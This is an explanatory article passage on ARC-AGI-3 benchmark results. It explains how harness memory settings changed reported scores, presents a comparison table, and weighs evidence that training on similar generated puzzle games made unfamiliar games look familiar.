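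An agent that learns the rules as it plays loses its progress if the harness discards what it has learned. Uber's test software similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness at any effort level.

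People disagree about which score is fair. OpenAI argues that its settings match how customers use its models. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the like-for-like comparison and expects a truly general system to manage with its own notes. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that different settings are acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The two scores measure performance under different memory settings, so the more useful one for a buyer is the one whose settings match the planned use.

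Comparisons across harnesses are misleading, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The gap between harnesses persisted in later results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores that the foundation released on 4 December, but it gives no Provider Adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2.

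| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### How training can make new games familiar

A model can score well on unfamiliar games by learning quickly during play, or because training has made the games more familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training raised scores in this way on its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. After millions of these, a new puzzle may be so similar to one from training that the model hardly needs to adapt. This could also happen by accident if the training data contains many such puzzles.

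Part of the foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of the ARC tests or of colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colour code ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but not that the model had seen the particular puzzles in the test.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. As one check, they looked for a single program that solved two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. The designers also kept 110 games private and published only 25. But developers can still learn the format and the kinds of mechanics from the published games, and can write thousands of similar games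 for training.

The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so such training was possible, but nobody outside the company knows whether it happened. The article also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

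If that is right, broad training has made more games familiar to the model, but others remain unfamiliar. A model that can state the rules before making a move is recognising a type of game rather than discovering one. That may be what a user wants, and people also rely on games they have played before. But it is a problem if somebody treats success on such games as evidence of how the system will handle a combination that its training did not cover.

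The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from one person's tests of a model that Astra has since outperformed. Astra completed games that outsiders had not seen, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. If the private games stayed private, Astra could not have memorised their solutions, though practice on similar games could have helped. ARC Prize considers the result real progress in learning unfamiliar rules, but cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.
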